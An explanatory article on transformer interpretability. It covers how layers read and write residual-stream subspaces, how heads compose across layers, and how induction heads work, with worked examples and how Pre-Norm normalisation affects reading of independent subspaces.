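# How Transformer Layers Pass Information Through Subspaces: Cross-Layer Composition and Induction Heads

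## What does it mean for a layer to write or read a subspace?

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then produces a probability for every token that could come next. The layers are connected only through a running total. Each layer adds numbers to this total, and every later layer computes from it. Cross-layer composition occurs when a later layer's computation depends on something particular that an earlier layer added. Much of the vocabulary for it comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early work of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs.

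### A running sum

A list of numbers is a vector, and the count of its numbers is its dimension. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test case, keeps a vector of 768 numbers at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, plus a learned vector for its place in the sequence. Twelve layers follow. Each contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that works on each position separately. Every one of these components computes a vector of the same 768 numbers, and the model adds it to what is already there. So the vector x_i that enters a layer at position i is exactly a sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes as

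```
x_i = emb(t_i) + pos(i) + sum of Δ_c(i) over all earlier components c
```

where t_i is the token at position i and Δ_c(i) is the vector that component c added there. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. To write to the stream is to add a vector to it. To read from the stream is to multiply it by a matrix of learned weights. The two verbs mean nothing more than that.

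Information therefore persists by default. A vector that a head adds in the first layer remains in the sum at the last layer unless another component adds its negative.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a cancellation in a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. They measured how much of one first-layer head's output b remained in the stream a at later points, using the ratio a·b/|b|², which is 1 when b is present in full and 0 when none of it remains. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer but was 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote vectors pointing the opposite way to b, and together they cancelled about 91% of it. The researchers then removed b from only the input that those heads use to compute what to write. The ratio after the third layer's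 heads was then 0.91, so the cancellation depended on reading b.

That last step is an ablation, which means removing or freezing a component or subspace to see what the model can no longer do. The ablated part can be set to zero, but Wang instead freezes a head at its average over a body of text. If an ablation damages a behaviour, that is evidence that the behaviour needed the ablated part, though it may have needed other parts too.

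One head in one small model is weak evidence about how common cancellation is. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compares the direction of each layer's output in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B with the direction of the stream it is added to. An output perpendicular to the stream suggests new information, an opposed output suggests erasure, and an aligned output suggests reinforcement. After the first few layers, the layers in the first half of the model mostly erased, and those in the second half mostly reinforced. The measure is coarse, because a layer that erases one thing while writing another looks as if it only erases. Still, it is enough to show that trained models do a good deal of deleting, even though addition preserves earlier information by default.

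The standard transformer has a single shared stream, but *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a model with two parallel streams. Its middle layers hardly change one stream, which therefore preserves early information while the other keeps changing.

### Subspace, projection and rank

If the residual stream had only three numbers, a vector such as (2, 3, 9) would be a point in a room, with the first two numbers giving its position on the floor and the third its height. A linear subspace is a set of vectors that contains every sum and multiple of its members. In three dimensions, the subspaces are the origin alone, any line or plane through the origin, and the whole space. The floor is a two-dimensional subspace. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the nearest point in that subspace, so the projection of (2, 3, 9) onto the floor is (2,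 3, 0), the point directly below it.

Now take a component with only one internal number. It reads with the weights (1, 1, 0), which gives 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, and writes along (0, 0, 1), which adds (0, 0, 5). The stream becomes (2, 3, 14). A single matrix describes the whole step from what the component reads to what it writes:

```
0  0  0
0  0  0
1  1  0
```

The matrix has nine entries, but its outputs all lie on one vertical line. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the space its outputs fill, so this matrix has rank 1.

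The component is just as limited in what it reads. It would also have computed 5 from (4, 1, 9), because its result doesn't change when we raise the height or add a multiple of (1, −1, 0) to the stream. The result depends only on the stream's projection onto the line through (1, 1, 0). In general, a component reads a subspace when its result depends only on the stream's projection onto that subspace. It writes a subspace when everything it can add to the stream lies in that subspace.

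### The four matrices of an attention head

An attention head in GPT-2 small has 64 internal dimensions and four learned matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn a 768-number stream vector into 64 numbers. The fourth, W_O, turns 64 numbers back into 768. For the current position i the head does the following:

1. It computes a query, W_Q x_i, from the current position, and a key, W_K x_j, from every position j up to and including the current one.
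2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by 8, the square root of 64. A function called softmax converts these scores into positive weights A_ij that sum to 1. These weights are the head's attention.
3. It computes a value, W_V x_j, at each position and averages the values using the attention weights.
4. It multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i.

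The queries, keys and values are intermediate results, and the head's effect on the stream depends on its weights only through two matrix products. Before the division by 8, the score between positions i and j is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, and the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K is called the QK matrix. At position i, the head adds the sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j, and the product W_OV = W_O W_V is called the OV matrix. The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, while the OV matrix determines what it takes from them and where in the stream the result goes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate, so two heads can attend to the same token and copy different information from it.

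Both products are 768 × 768 matrices with about 590,000 entries each, and a matrix of that shape could read and write the entire stream. But these two are built through a bottleneck 64 numbers wide, so their rank is at most 64. As Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) point out in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, a low-rank matrix has access only to a linear subspace. At least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions have no effect on a head's values, and the same count holds separately for its queries and for its keys. Everything the head writes falls within a fixed 64-dimensional subspace.

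This lets one vector hold different pieces of information at once. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) works through a simple case. Each position starts with two terms, a token embedding and a position embedding. A head that attends to one other position adds transformed copies of that position's two terms, for a total of four. If a head in the next layer attends to another position that also has four terms, the total becomes eight. These terms encode the identities and positions of four different tokens, and the OV matrices they passed through have moved each into its own subspace. A third head could then build its queries and keys from any of them. By the middle of a model, the vector at a token's position may therefore contain a lot of information about other tokens, which is one reason Elhage and colleagues prefer "residual stream" to the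 older term "embedding".

The residual stream is too small for every component to have its own subspace without overlap. In GPT-2 small, twelve 64-dimensional subspaces would fill the 768-dimensional stream exactly, but the model has twelve heads in every layer, 144 in all. The MLPs add to the crowding. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions. Some heads use fewer than their 64 dimensions in practice, but components must still share. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, with some interference between them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class its presence in large language models as a hypothesis.

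### Virtual weights

Suppose an earlier layer writes through an output matrix W_O and a later layer reads through an input matrix W_I. If the earlier layer's internal result is z, it adds W_O z to the stream. The later layer multiplies the whole stream by W_I, and because the stream is a sum, W_I W_O z is one term of the result. The other terms may be large, but they do not alter this one. The product W_I W_O therefore acts as a direct connection between the two layers, however many others lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights because the model does not store them as parameters.

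In the three-dimensional example, the component wrote 5 along (0, 0, 1). A later component that reads with (0, 0, 1) is connected to it by a virtual weight of 1 and reads the full 5. For one that reads with (1, −1, 0), the virtual weight is 0. Between two heads in GPT-2 small, the virtual weights form a 64 × 64 matrix, which is zero exactly when every direction the earlier head can write is perpendicular to every direction the later head reads. A head has three reading matrices, so an earlier head's output can enter its queries, keys or values. These cases are called Q-, K- and V-composition.

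In the usual design, known as Pre-Norm, the model rescales the stream vector to a fixed length before each layer reads it. Virtual weights therefore give an earlier layer's contribution only up to a scaling factor that depends on everything else in the stream.

The stream's individual coordinates have no special role, because we can rotate the whole space without changing the model's output. Suppose we choose a rotation R of the 768-dimensional space, then replace every output matrix W_O with R W_O and every input matrix W_I with W_I Rᵀ. All the stream vectors rotate together, and each virtual weight W_I W_O becomes W_I Rᵀ R W_O, which equals the original because Rᵀ undoes R. The rescaling is also unaffected, because rotation preserves lengths. As *ARO* (2026) notes, the same rotation must be applied across the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix. In models that use LayerNorm,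 an older form of the rescaling that also subtracts the vector's average, engineers must first fold that subtraction into the neighbouring weights, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to run language models with 4-bit numbers.

So the architecture gives no reason to expect the 137th number of the stream to mean anything by itself. Neurons are different, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so rotating them would change the result. Rotating the stream does not change whether the subspace that one component writes overlaps with the subspace that another reads.

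### What depth would be without composition

In interpretability research, a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a behaviour, along with the connections between them. A circuit can span layers only if these connections are non-zero.

In a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, let x_0 be the stream at a position before the first layer, and let a be the sum of what the first layer writes there. A second-layer head reads W(x_0 + a) = W x_0 + W a, where W is its query, key or value matrix. If W a is zero for all three matrices at every position, the head reads what it would have read from x_0, so it could be moved to the first layer. If this were true of every second-layer head, two layers of twelve heads would be equivalent to one layer of twenty-four. Apart from the rescaling, adding more such layers would only add more heads to that single layer.

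Elhage and colleagues showed that each attention head in a single layer works with patterns of the form "A … B C". At token B, the head attends back to an earlier token A and raises the probability that C comes next. One matrix determines which A the head attends to from B, and a separate matrix determines which C becomes more likely given A. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Heads in a single layer also can't use each other's outputs to choose where to attend. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by copying, needs a head that uses an earlier head's output in this way.

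It is less clear how heavily large models rely on composition. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on grade-school math problems and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though the late layers mattered just as much for the final prediction. The model did not rely on deeper layers for harder problems or problems with more steps. The researchers also removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in turn and measured only the effects on later tokens. In this test, however, a few pairs of layers showed much larger effects than the rest, and the layers in a pair were not always close together. We would expect this pattern if composition across positions depends on a limited number of specific connections.

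## How does an induction head use what an earlier layer wrote?

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes only what it carries from the positions it attends to. Induction heads usually depend on K-composition.

### Three kinds of composition

Let head 1 be in an earlier layer than head 2, and let a number in parentheses show which head a matrix belongs to. When head 1 attends to a position with stream vector x, it adds a multiple of W_OV(1) x to the stream. Head 2 then reads the result with its own matrices, which gives three products:

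```
Q-composition:   W_Q(2) W_OV(1)
K-composition:   W_K(2) W_OV(1)
V-composition:   W_V(2) W_OV(1)
```

Any combination of the three can be non-zero for the same pair of heads.

The effect on attention becomes visible when we multiply out head 2's score. Let e_i be the original embedding at position i and a_i the vector that head 1 added there. Leaving aside the other heads and the rescaling, the score between positions i and j is:

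```
(e_i + a_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + a_j)
    =  e_iᵀ W_QK e_j      no composition
    +  a_iᵀ W_QK e_j      Q-composition
    +  e_iᵀ W_QK a_j      K-composition
    +  a_iᵀ W_QK a_j      both at once
```

A first-layer head's score has only the top line, so it compares the token at i with the token at j. But a_j mixes information from position j and earlier positions, so K-composition lets head 2 attend to position j because of a token at an earlier position.

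V-composition does not change the attention weights. Suppose head 1 moves information from position m to position j with weight A(1)_jm, and head 2 moves it from j to i with weight A(2)_ij. Summing the products of these weights over all intermediate positions j gives entry (i, m) of the matrix product A(2)A(1). The information also passes through both OV matrices, so the pair behaves like one head with attention pattern A(2)A(1) and OV matrix W_OV(2)W_OV(1). Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. It still only moves information between positions, so it adds no new kind of operation. Q- and K-composition don't reduce in this way, because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's softmax and changes its attention weights.

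A virtual head can use little of the capacity of the heads that form it. In an exercise from the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series that published Elhage and colleagues' work, two heads in successive layers both attend to the previous token, and each can carry four numbers. The later head uses three of its four for information about the previous token. It uses the fourth to copy a number that the earlier head had already moved forward one token, so that number has now moved two. The pair can therefore carry information from two tokens back using an eighth of its combined capacity. Many virtual heads are also possible, since two layers of twelve heads contain 144 pairs with one head from each layer.

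The task affects which kind of composition a model learns. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a two-layer model with one head per layer. The model reads a sentence with two names, one of them repeated, and must produce the other name. Removing Q-composition reduced its accuracy by about 100%, removing V-composition by about 93%, and removing K-composition by only about 27%. Induction, by contrast, usually relies on K-composition.

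### The induction circuit on five tokens

If the text "START Harry Potter met Harry" repeats itself, "Potter" comes next. (START is a special token that marks the beginning.) A model can predict this from the text alone, even if the two words never appeared together in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads that does this. A previous-token head writes the identity of each token at the position after it, and an induction head in a later layer uses that information to determine where it attends.

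To follow the circuit by hand, give the stream four separate blocks, the same four that Menary and colleagues use to explain it:

- **Position** has five numbers, with a 1 for the token's own position and 0 elsewhere.
- **Type** has four numbers, one each for START, Harry, Potter and met, with a 1 for the token itself.
- **Previous type** has the same four slots, all 0 at the start.
- **Predicted next type** also has four slots, all 0 at the start.

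Menary and colleagues treat each block as a semantic subspace, their term for an independent part of the stream that can by itself fully determine where a head attends. In real models, such blocks don't occupy consecutive coordinates, but any set of independent subspaces would work the same way.

Head 1 is the previous-token head. Its QK matrix reads only the position block and gives a very high score when the key's position is one less than the query's. Its OV matrix reads the type block at the attended position and writes it into the previous-type block at the current position. "Potter" therefore receives the label "Harry", and "met" receives "Potter". START has nothing before it, and a head cannot attend forwards, so START attends to itself and receives its own label.

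Head 2 is the induction head. Its query reads the type block, which for the last token contains "Harry". Its keys read the previous-type block. Let a match be worth 5, after the usual division, and a mismatch 0. The scores from the last token are then:

| Position | Type | Previous type | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | START | START | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Harry | START | 0 | 0.007 |
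| 3 | Potter | Harry | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | met | Potter | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | Harry | met | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention on "Potter" is e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97. Head 1's labels shift the match forward by one position. If head 2's keys had read the type block instead, the query would have matched the two occurrences of "Harry", and the head would have copied "Harry".

Head 2's values come from a different block than its keys. The head reads the type of each attended position, averages the types using the attention weights, and writes the average into the predicted-next block of the last token. That block then contains 0.974 for Potter, 0.013 for Harry (from two positions), and 0.007 each for START and met. The final output matrix reads the block and raises the probability of "Potter" far more than the rest.

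Head 1 writes only to the previous-type block. Head 2's keys read that block, so the K-composition product is non-zero. Its queries and values read the type block, so the Q- and V-composition products are zero.

Without START, the circuit slightly favours the wrong word. In "Harry Potter met Harry", the first "Harry" can attend only to itself, so head 1 labels it as preceded by "Harry". The last token's query then matches two keys, the false one at the first "Harry" and the correct one at "Potter". Each receives e⁵/(2e⁵ + 2), or about 0.497, of the attention. The predicted-next block ends up with 0.500 for "Harry" and 0.497 for "Potter". With START at the beginning, START is the token that gets the false label, "preceded by START". No later token has the type START, so no later query matches that label.

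START also gives the head somewhere to attend when there is no match. Attention weights must sum to 1, and at "met", which has not occurred before, all four scores are 0, so the head would copy a quarter of each token so far. Elhage and colleagues found that when there is no match, trained induction heads attend to START and do nothing. They can do this because the value at such a resting position is small. In the example, we could give START a fixed score of 3 and a value of zero. At "met", 87% of the attention would then go to START and write nothing, while at the final "Harry" the correct match would still receive 87%.

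### The match as a term in the score

Elhage and colleagues generalise this calculation with path expansion, which means writing each stream vector as a sum and multiplying everything out. Every resulting term of an attention score has the form A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. The symbol ⊗ joins three operations that act separately. A_q describes how information moved between positions before it reached the query, and A_k does the same for the key. W compares the two tokens that arrive. Written out, with t_m standing for the token at position m as a list of zeros with a single 1, the term adds

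```
sum over m and n of   (A_q)_im (A_k)_jn  t_mᵀ W t_n
```

to the score between positions i and j. For a second-layer head above twelve first-layer heads, each side has thirteen options: any of the twelve heads, or Id, the identity, which means that the information did not move. That makes 169 terms, of which one involves no composition, twelve involve only Q-composition, twelve only K-composition, and 144 both.

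The induction circuit needs only one of them, Id ⊗ A ⊗ W, where A is the attention pattern of the previous-token head. A moves the key token forward by one position and the query token stays in place, so the double sum reduces to t_iᵀ W t_(j−1). This is large when W gives high scores to identical tokens and the current token matches the token at position j−1. In the five-token example, W is 5 times the 4 × 4 identity matrix. In a real model, W is W_Eᵀ W_QK(2) W_OV(1) W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix, and W has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

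Other terms give other kinds of match. Some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the previous token. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this head lets the model match a longer sequence by comparing the token before the current one with the token two places before the candidate.

A model whose current token is hidden needs another term. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, studied masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Every hidden position starts with the same embedding, so that embedding alone cannot supply a useful query. In the six models they decomposed, the same first-layer head supplied both the query at the hidden position and the key at the matching one, giving a term of the form A ⊗ A ⊗ W. This term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other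 term contributed less than 2.4. Some induction heads matched the previous token in this way and others matched the next token, so these models could copy from later text as well as earlier text.

### What trained models do

Elhage and colleagues analysed a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They compared the size of each composition product with the sizes of the matrices in it. The only significant composition they found was K-composition between a single first-layer head and several induction heads in the second layer. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less strongly to the current token and the token two positions back. Most of the model's heads were not involved in any substantial composition.

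The team later found a bug in the code for this comparison. In the corrected results, the connection from the previous-token head remains, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The single-source circuit is therefore a simplification even for this small model.

Individual pairs with small V-composition scores might still have a large combined effect, so the researchers tested all the virtual heads together. They first ran the model and saved its attention patterns. In a second run, they held the patterns fixed and gave every head only the original embeddings to read, saving what each head wrote. In a third run, they added those saved outputs back in. This measured the model's performance with the correct attention patterns but with no information passing through two heads in a row. Virtual heads made only a small difference. The test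 does not measure the effects of Q- and K-composition, because the saved patterns already included them.

Elhage and colleagues also checked whether the weights perform the right operations. In an induction head, W must match identical tokens, and the OV path must raise the probability of whichever token the head attends to. In the five-token example, both matrices are multiples of the identity, so they stretch every vector without turning it. A vector that a matrix only stretches or flips is an eigenvector, and the stretching factor (negative for a flip) is its eigenvalue. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying.

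The result is evidence for the mechanism, even though the researchers chose these heads for their large K-composition. That choice doesn't make the evidence circular, because a large product could just as easily have had negative eigenvalues. The result isn't proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some individual tokens.

A behavioural test can identify induction heads without analysing the weights. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually follow which would not help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current one. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by this test, as a head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token after the earlier copy and raises that token's probability. This definition is convenient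 for large models, where MLPs make the weights hard to analyse. It doesn't specify how the head finds the right position, so we need ablations to find out.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, ran one on a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters. On repeated random tokens, one induction head put 0.70 of its attention on the correct position. After they removed the model's two previous-token heads, the figure was 0.01. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar test on three larger models, in which the researchers removed eight or nine previous-token heads and measured how often the model's top prediction on an induction task was correct:

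| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The Pythia result fits the circuit well. The OLMo result also supports it, but accuracy there was only 1% to begin with. In OLMoE, removing random heads did most of the damage that removing previous-token heads did, so that comparison provides little evidence about previous-token heads in particular.

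Fittschen and colleagues wrote an induction circuit by hand into a randomly initialised model. Their design resembles the five-token example, with a 64-dimensional subspace for each block. Three first-layer heads copy the current token into one subspace, and two previous-token heads copy the preceding token into another. Four induction heads build their queries from the current-token subspace and their keys from the previous-token subspace, then write the copied token into a third subspace.

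The main thing this model lacks is the position block, because it uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position and add nothing about position to the stream. Instead, the first layer's MLP writes the same constant vector at every position. The previous-token heads build both query and key from this constant, so only the difference in rotation can affect the score, and the weights make the score peak at a distance of one token. Before any training, the four induction heads put 0.74 to 0.81 of their attention on the correct position.

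This shows that the mechanism is sufficient, but trained circuits are messier. In the trained model that Fittschen and colleagues used as their guide, 53% of one induction head's key came through one previous-token head and 35% through the other. About half of its query came through the first layer's MLP, so even the current token's identity reached the head largely through another component.

Closer study of small models has also exposed gaps in the simple account. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests explanations of the induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. The researchers could confirm which components mattered, but did not find a fully specific explanation. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers* likewise concludes that the ideal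 mechanism is incomplete, and that neither of two more detailed hypotheses explains a trained two-layer model well. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the connection between the two heads than for any exact formula for the attention score.

### Why one layer of attention is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at "Potter" and the query at the final "Harry" each depend only on the word there and its position. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the two positions initially share no information, so nothing marks "Potter" as the word that followed "Harry". A previous-token head in the same layer would add that information too late for the other heads to read.

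Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this intuition in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. For a one-layer transformer to solve the task on all sequences of length n, the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to n, even with only three kinds of token. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed embedding dimension are enough, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

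The proof uses a communication puzzle. Alice has a string of k bits, f_1 to f_k, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit f_i. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so her message must let him recover any of them, which takes at least k bits.

Now arrange the bits in a sequence of length n = 2k + 1:

```
e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 ... e_k f_k ?
```

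Bob chooses the e's. He sets the one directly before the bit he wants, f_i, to a question mark and the rest to 0. The final question mark then has exactly one earlier copy, which is followed by f_i, so a transformer that performs induction must output f_i.

If the transformer has only one layer, Alice and Bob can split its work. A head's output at the last position is one sum divided by another, and each term in either sum depends on the final question mark and a single other token. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her bits without knowing Bob's tokens. She sends him the totals, which take on the order of hmp bits for all the heads. Bob adds his own terms, completes the calculation and gets the answer. Any method needs at least k bits, so hmp must be at least proportional to k, which is about half of n.

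This shortcut doesn't work with a second layer. After the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's bits can contain information about the token before it, which is what a previous-token head writes. Only Bob knows that token, so Alice can no longer compute her totals alone.

The theorem concerns growth with sequence length and does not rule out induction in a one-layer model of ordinary size. One layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and 768 dimensions. At 16 bits of precision, hmp is about 147,000, while the model reads at most 1,024 tokens. The evidence that such one-layer models fail in practice comes from training them.

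Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models. Catruna and Radoi trained ordinary and masked diffusion models with one, two and three layers. Induction stayed near zero in every one-layer model, while the deeper models learned it. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) trained models on a synthetic matching task and found that previous-token heads always appeared in an earlier layer than induction heads.

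A small experiment in the forum post *1 layer induction heads and some research* separates the effect of running heads in sequence from the effect of adding layers. When two heads read the same input in parallel, the model learned only to attend to a broad region about one repetition back, and its induction score never rose above about 0.06. Induction appeared when one head read the other's output within what the post counts as a single layer. Corrupting the input to the keys did the most damage, as expected from K-composition. Induction requires one head to read after another has written, which takes two layers in a standard transformer.

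*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers can also represent induction heads of any order k, which match the last k tokens instead of only the last one.

### Copying a position instead of a token

Some transformers could perform induction by another route, which Elhage and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. Instead of labelling each token with its predecessor, the first head finds the earlier copy of the current token and records where it was. The exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread construct this version step by step. On "START Harry Potter met Harry", it works as follows:

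1. At position 5, head 1 attends to an earlier token of the same type, with an extra term in its score that keeps it from attending to itself. It finds "Harry" at position 2.
2. Its OV matrix reads the position block there and writes the code for 2 into a spare block at position 5.
3. Head 2's query reads the spare block and changes the code for 2 into the code for 3.
4. Head 2's keys read the ordinary position block, so the query matches position 3. The head attends to "Potter" and copies it.

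The third step needs a single matrix that adds one to any position, which sine and cosine codes make possible. If the pair (cos αn, sin αn) represents position n, rotating it by the angle α gives (cos α(n + 1), sin α(n + 1)), whatever n is. The full code uses several such pairs with different angles, and head 2's query matrix rotates each pair by its own angle. Head 1's output now enters head 2's queries, so this is Q-composition.

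The two versions behave differently when a token has occurred more than once. If "Harry" had appeared twice before, both of the words that followed it would keep their full score of 5 with previous-token labels. With pointer arithmetic, head 1 would divide its attention and write the average of two position codes, so each of those words would score only about half as much, and head 2's attention would be less sharp.

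Pointer arithmetic also requires the first head to carry position information through its values. This is possible in GPT-2 because position vectors are added to the stream. Rotary models put position only into queries and keys. A model might reconstruct position information in the stream by some other means, but *Induction heads illustrated* reports no known evidence that any model does this for induction. It also notes that pointer-arithmetic heads seem to form less easily than K-composition heads. The two-layer model in which Elhage and colleagues found only K-composition also added positions only to queries and keys, which ruled out pointer arithmetic.

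## When can a later layer read one subspace without interference from the others?

In the five-token example, each head could easily read only one block of the stream because nothing rescaled the stream. A Pre-Norm model divides the whole vector by its length before every read, so the contents of one block can change how strongly a head reads another. Menary and colleagues worked out what form the stored information must take to prevent this.

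### An exact definition

Suppose a stream vector x is a sum of parts, x = x_pos + x_type + ..., with one part for each kind of information. Menary and colleagues call the space that one part occupies a semantic subspace if its content can vary independently of everything else and a head's attention scores can depend on that content alone. For example, the space that x_pos occupies qualifies if a head can produce scores that stay exactly the same when we replace the word at every position. The content need not be anything people have a name for.

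Semantic separability means that different semantic subspaces can fully determine the attention of different heads. Menary and colleagues use the term compositional annotation for when one layer creates a semantic subspace and a later layer extracts it, as with the "preceded by Harry" label. Compositional annotation is therefore cross-layer composition with the extra condition that the later head's scores depend only on the label.

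### Without normalisation, linear independence is enough

If a two-dimensional stream contains one feature along a = (1, 0) with strength s and another along b = (1, 1)/√2 with strength t, the stream is s·a + t·b. A component that reads the stream by taking its dot product with a gets s + 0.71t, which mixes the two strengths. Reading with (1, −1) instead gives exactly s, because (1, −1) is perpendicular to b.

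So the features only have to be linearly independent, not perpendicular. Linear independence means that no feature's direction is a linear combination of the others'. If we add a third feature along c = (0, 1), this fails, because c equals √2·b − a. The only vector perpendicular to both b and c is zero, so no component can read a without interference from the other two.

The first theorem of Menary and colleagues states this condition for whole subspaces. A head's score is x · (W_QK y), where x and y are the stream vectors at the query position and the attended position. Split x into x_A, which the head should use, and the rest. The score depends on x_A alone only if W_QK y is perpendicular to the rest but not to x_A. If the subspace of x_A shared a direction with the rest, the head could not read that direction without also reading the rest. The same argument applies to y. The QK matrix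 must therefore discard the information the head doesn't use, which a low-rank matrix can do.

A later layer can read a feature exactly if the features are linearly independent, but noise affects the reading least when they are perpendicular. The reader (1, −1) has length √2, so random noise in the stream has √2 times the effect it would have on a reader of length 1. In general, the factor is 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two features, so it rises from 1 at 90° to about 5.8 at 10°.

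### How Pre-Norm mixes subspaces

*Transforming Rank* (2026) notes that Pre-Norm has replaced the original transformer's design, which normalised the stream after each addition. The usual method is RMSNorm, which divides x by its length |x| and then multiplies each coordinate by a constant. We can merge the constants into the next weight matrix, so only the division matters here.

Let P_α be the linear map that keeps the part x_α and removes all the others. Such a map exists whenever the subspaces are linearly independent. After Pre-Norm, it gives

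```
P_α (x / |x|)  =  x_α / |x|  =  x_α / |sum of all x_β|
```

The numerator contains only the part we want, but the denominator depends on every part. Changing a head's weights can't correct for this, because the weights are the same at every position while |x| can differ. The overall size of the stream also has no effect on what a component computes, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls "layernorm blindness".

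Two tokens are enough to show the problem. Suppose a head's key reads only the first position coordinate, and the type parts lie in separate dimensions, perpendicular to position:

| Token | Position part | Length of type part | Total length | Score without normalisation | Score with Pre-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 0.71 |
| B | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.5 | 2.06 | 1.6 | 0.78 |

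Without normalisation, token A has the higher score. With Pre-Norm, token B does, although the position parts going into the normalisation are unchanged and equal in length. The order changes only because B's type part is shorter than A's. This makes B's total length smaller, so dividing by that length leaves B with the larger position part.

Making the head more selective doesn't help. If we multiply the normalised scores by 20, softmax gives B 80% of the attention, and if we multiply them by 100, it gives B 99.9%.

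This reordering comes from the keys. The query also passes through Pre-Norm, but all the scores at one position use the same query, so rescaling it multiplies them all by the same positive number. In the five-token example, the match scored 5 and the four mismatches scored 0, which gave "Potter" 97% of the attention. With a query half as long, the match scores 2.5 and "Potter" gets 75%. With a query twice as long, it gets more than 99.9%. Rescaling the query sharpens or flattens the attention, but "Potter" still gets the most.

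But each key has its own divisor. If A and B have positive scores and A's is higher, Pre-Norm reverses their order when the ratio of A's score to B's is smaller than the ratio of A's total length to B's. In the table, the score ratio is 1.25 and the length ratio is 1.37, so B ends up ahead. Menary and colleagues use the term "circuit collapse" for cases where such a disturbance makes a sharply focused head switch to a different token.

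The risk depends on how similar the keys are. Suppose that, before normalisation, two keys have the same length, one points in the same direction as the query, and the other is at an angle θ to it. Their scores then differ by a factor of 1/cos θ. At 60° this factor is 2, so the first token's stream vector would have to be more than twice as long as the second's to reverse the order. If the second key is perpendicular to the query, its score is 0 and rescaling can't change it, which is why the mismatches in the five-token example could never score higher than the match.

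### Perpendicular spheres

The interference disappears if |x| is always the same. The squared length of a sum is

```
|x|² = sum of |x_α|² over all parts + 2 × sum of x_α · x_β over all pairs
```

The parts can vary independently, so the total has to stay the same for every combination of their values. Menary and colleagues show in their second theorem that this requires each part to have a constant length and every pair of parts to be perpendicular. Each part's possible values then lie on a sphere around the origin, and the spheres lie in perpendicular subspaces.

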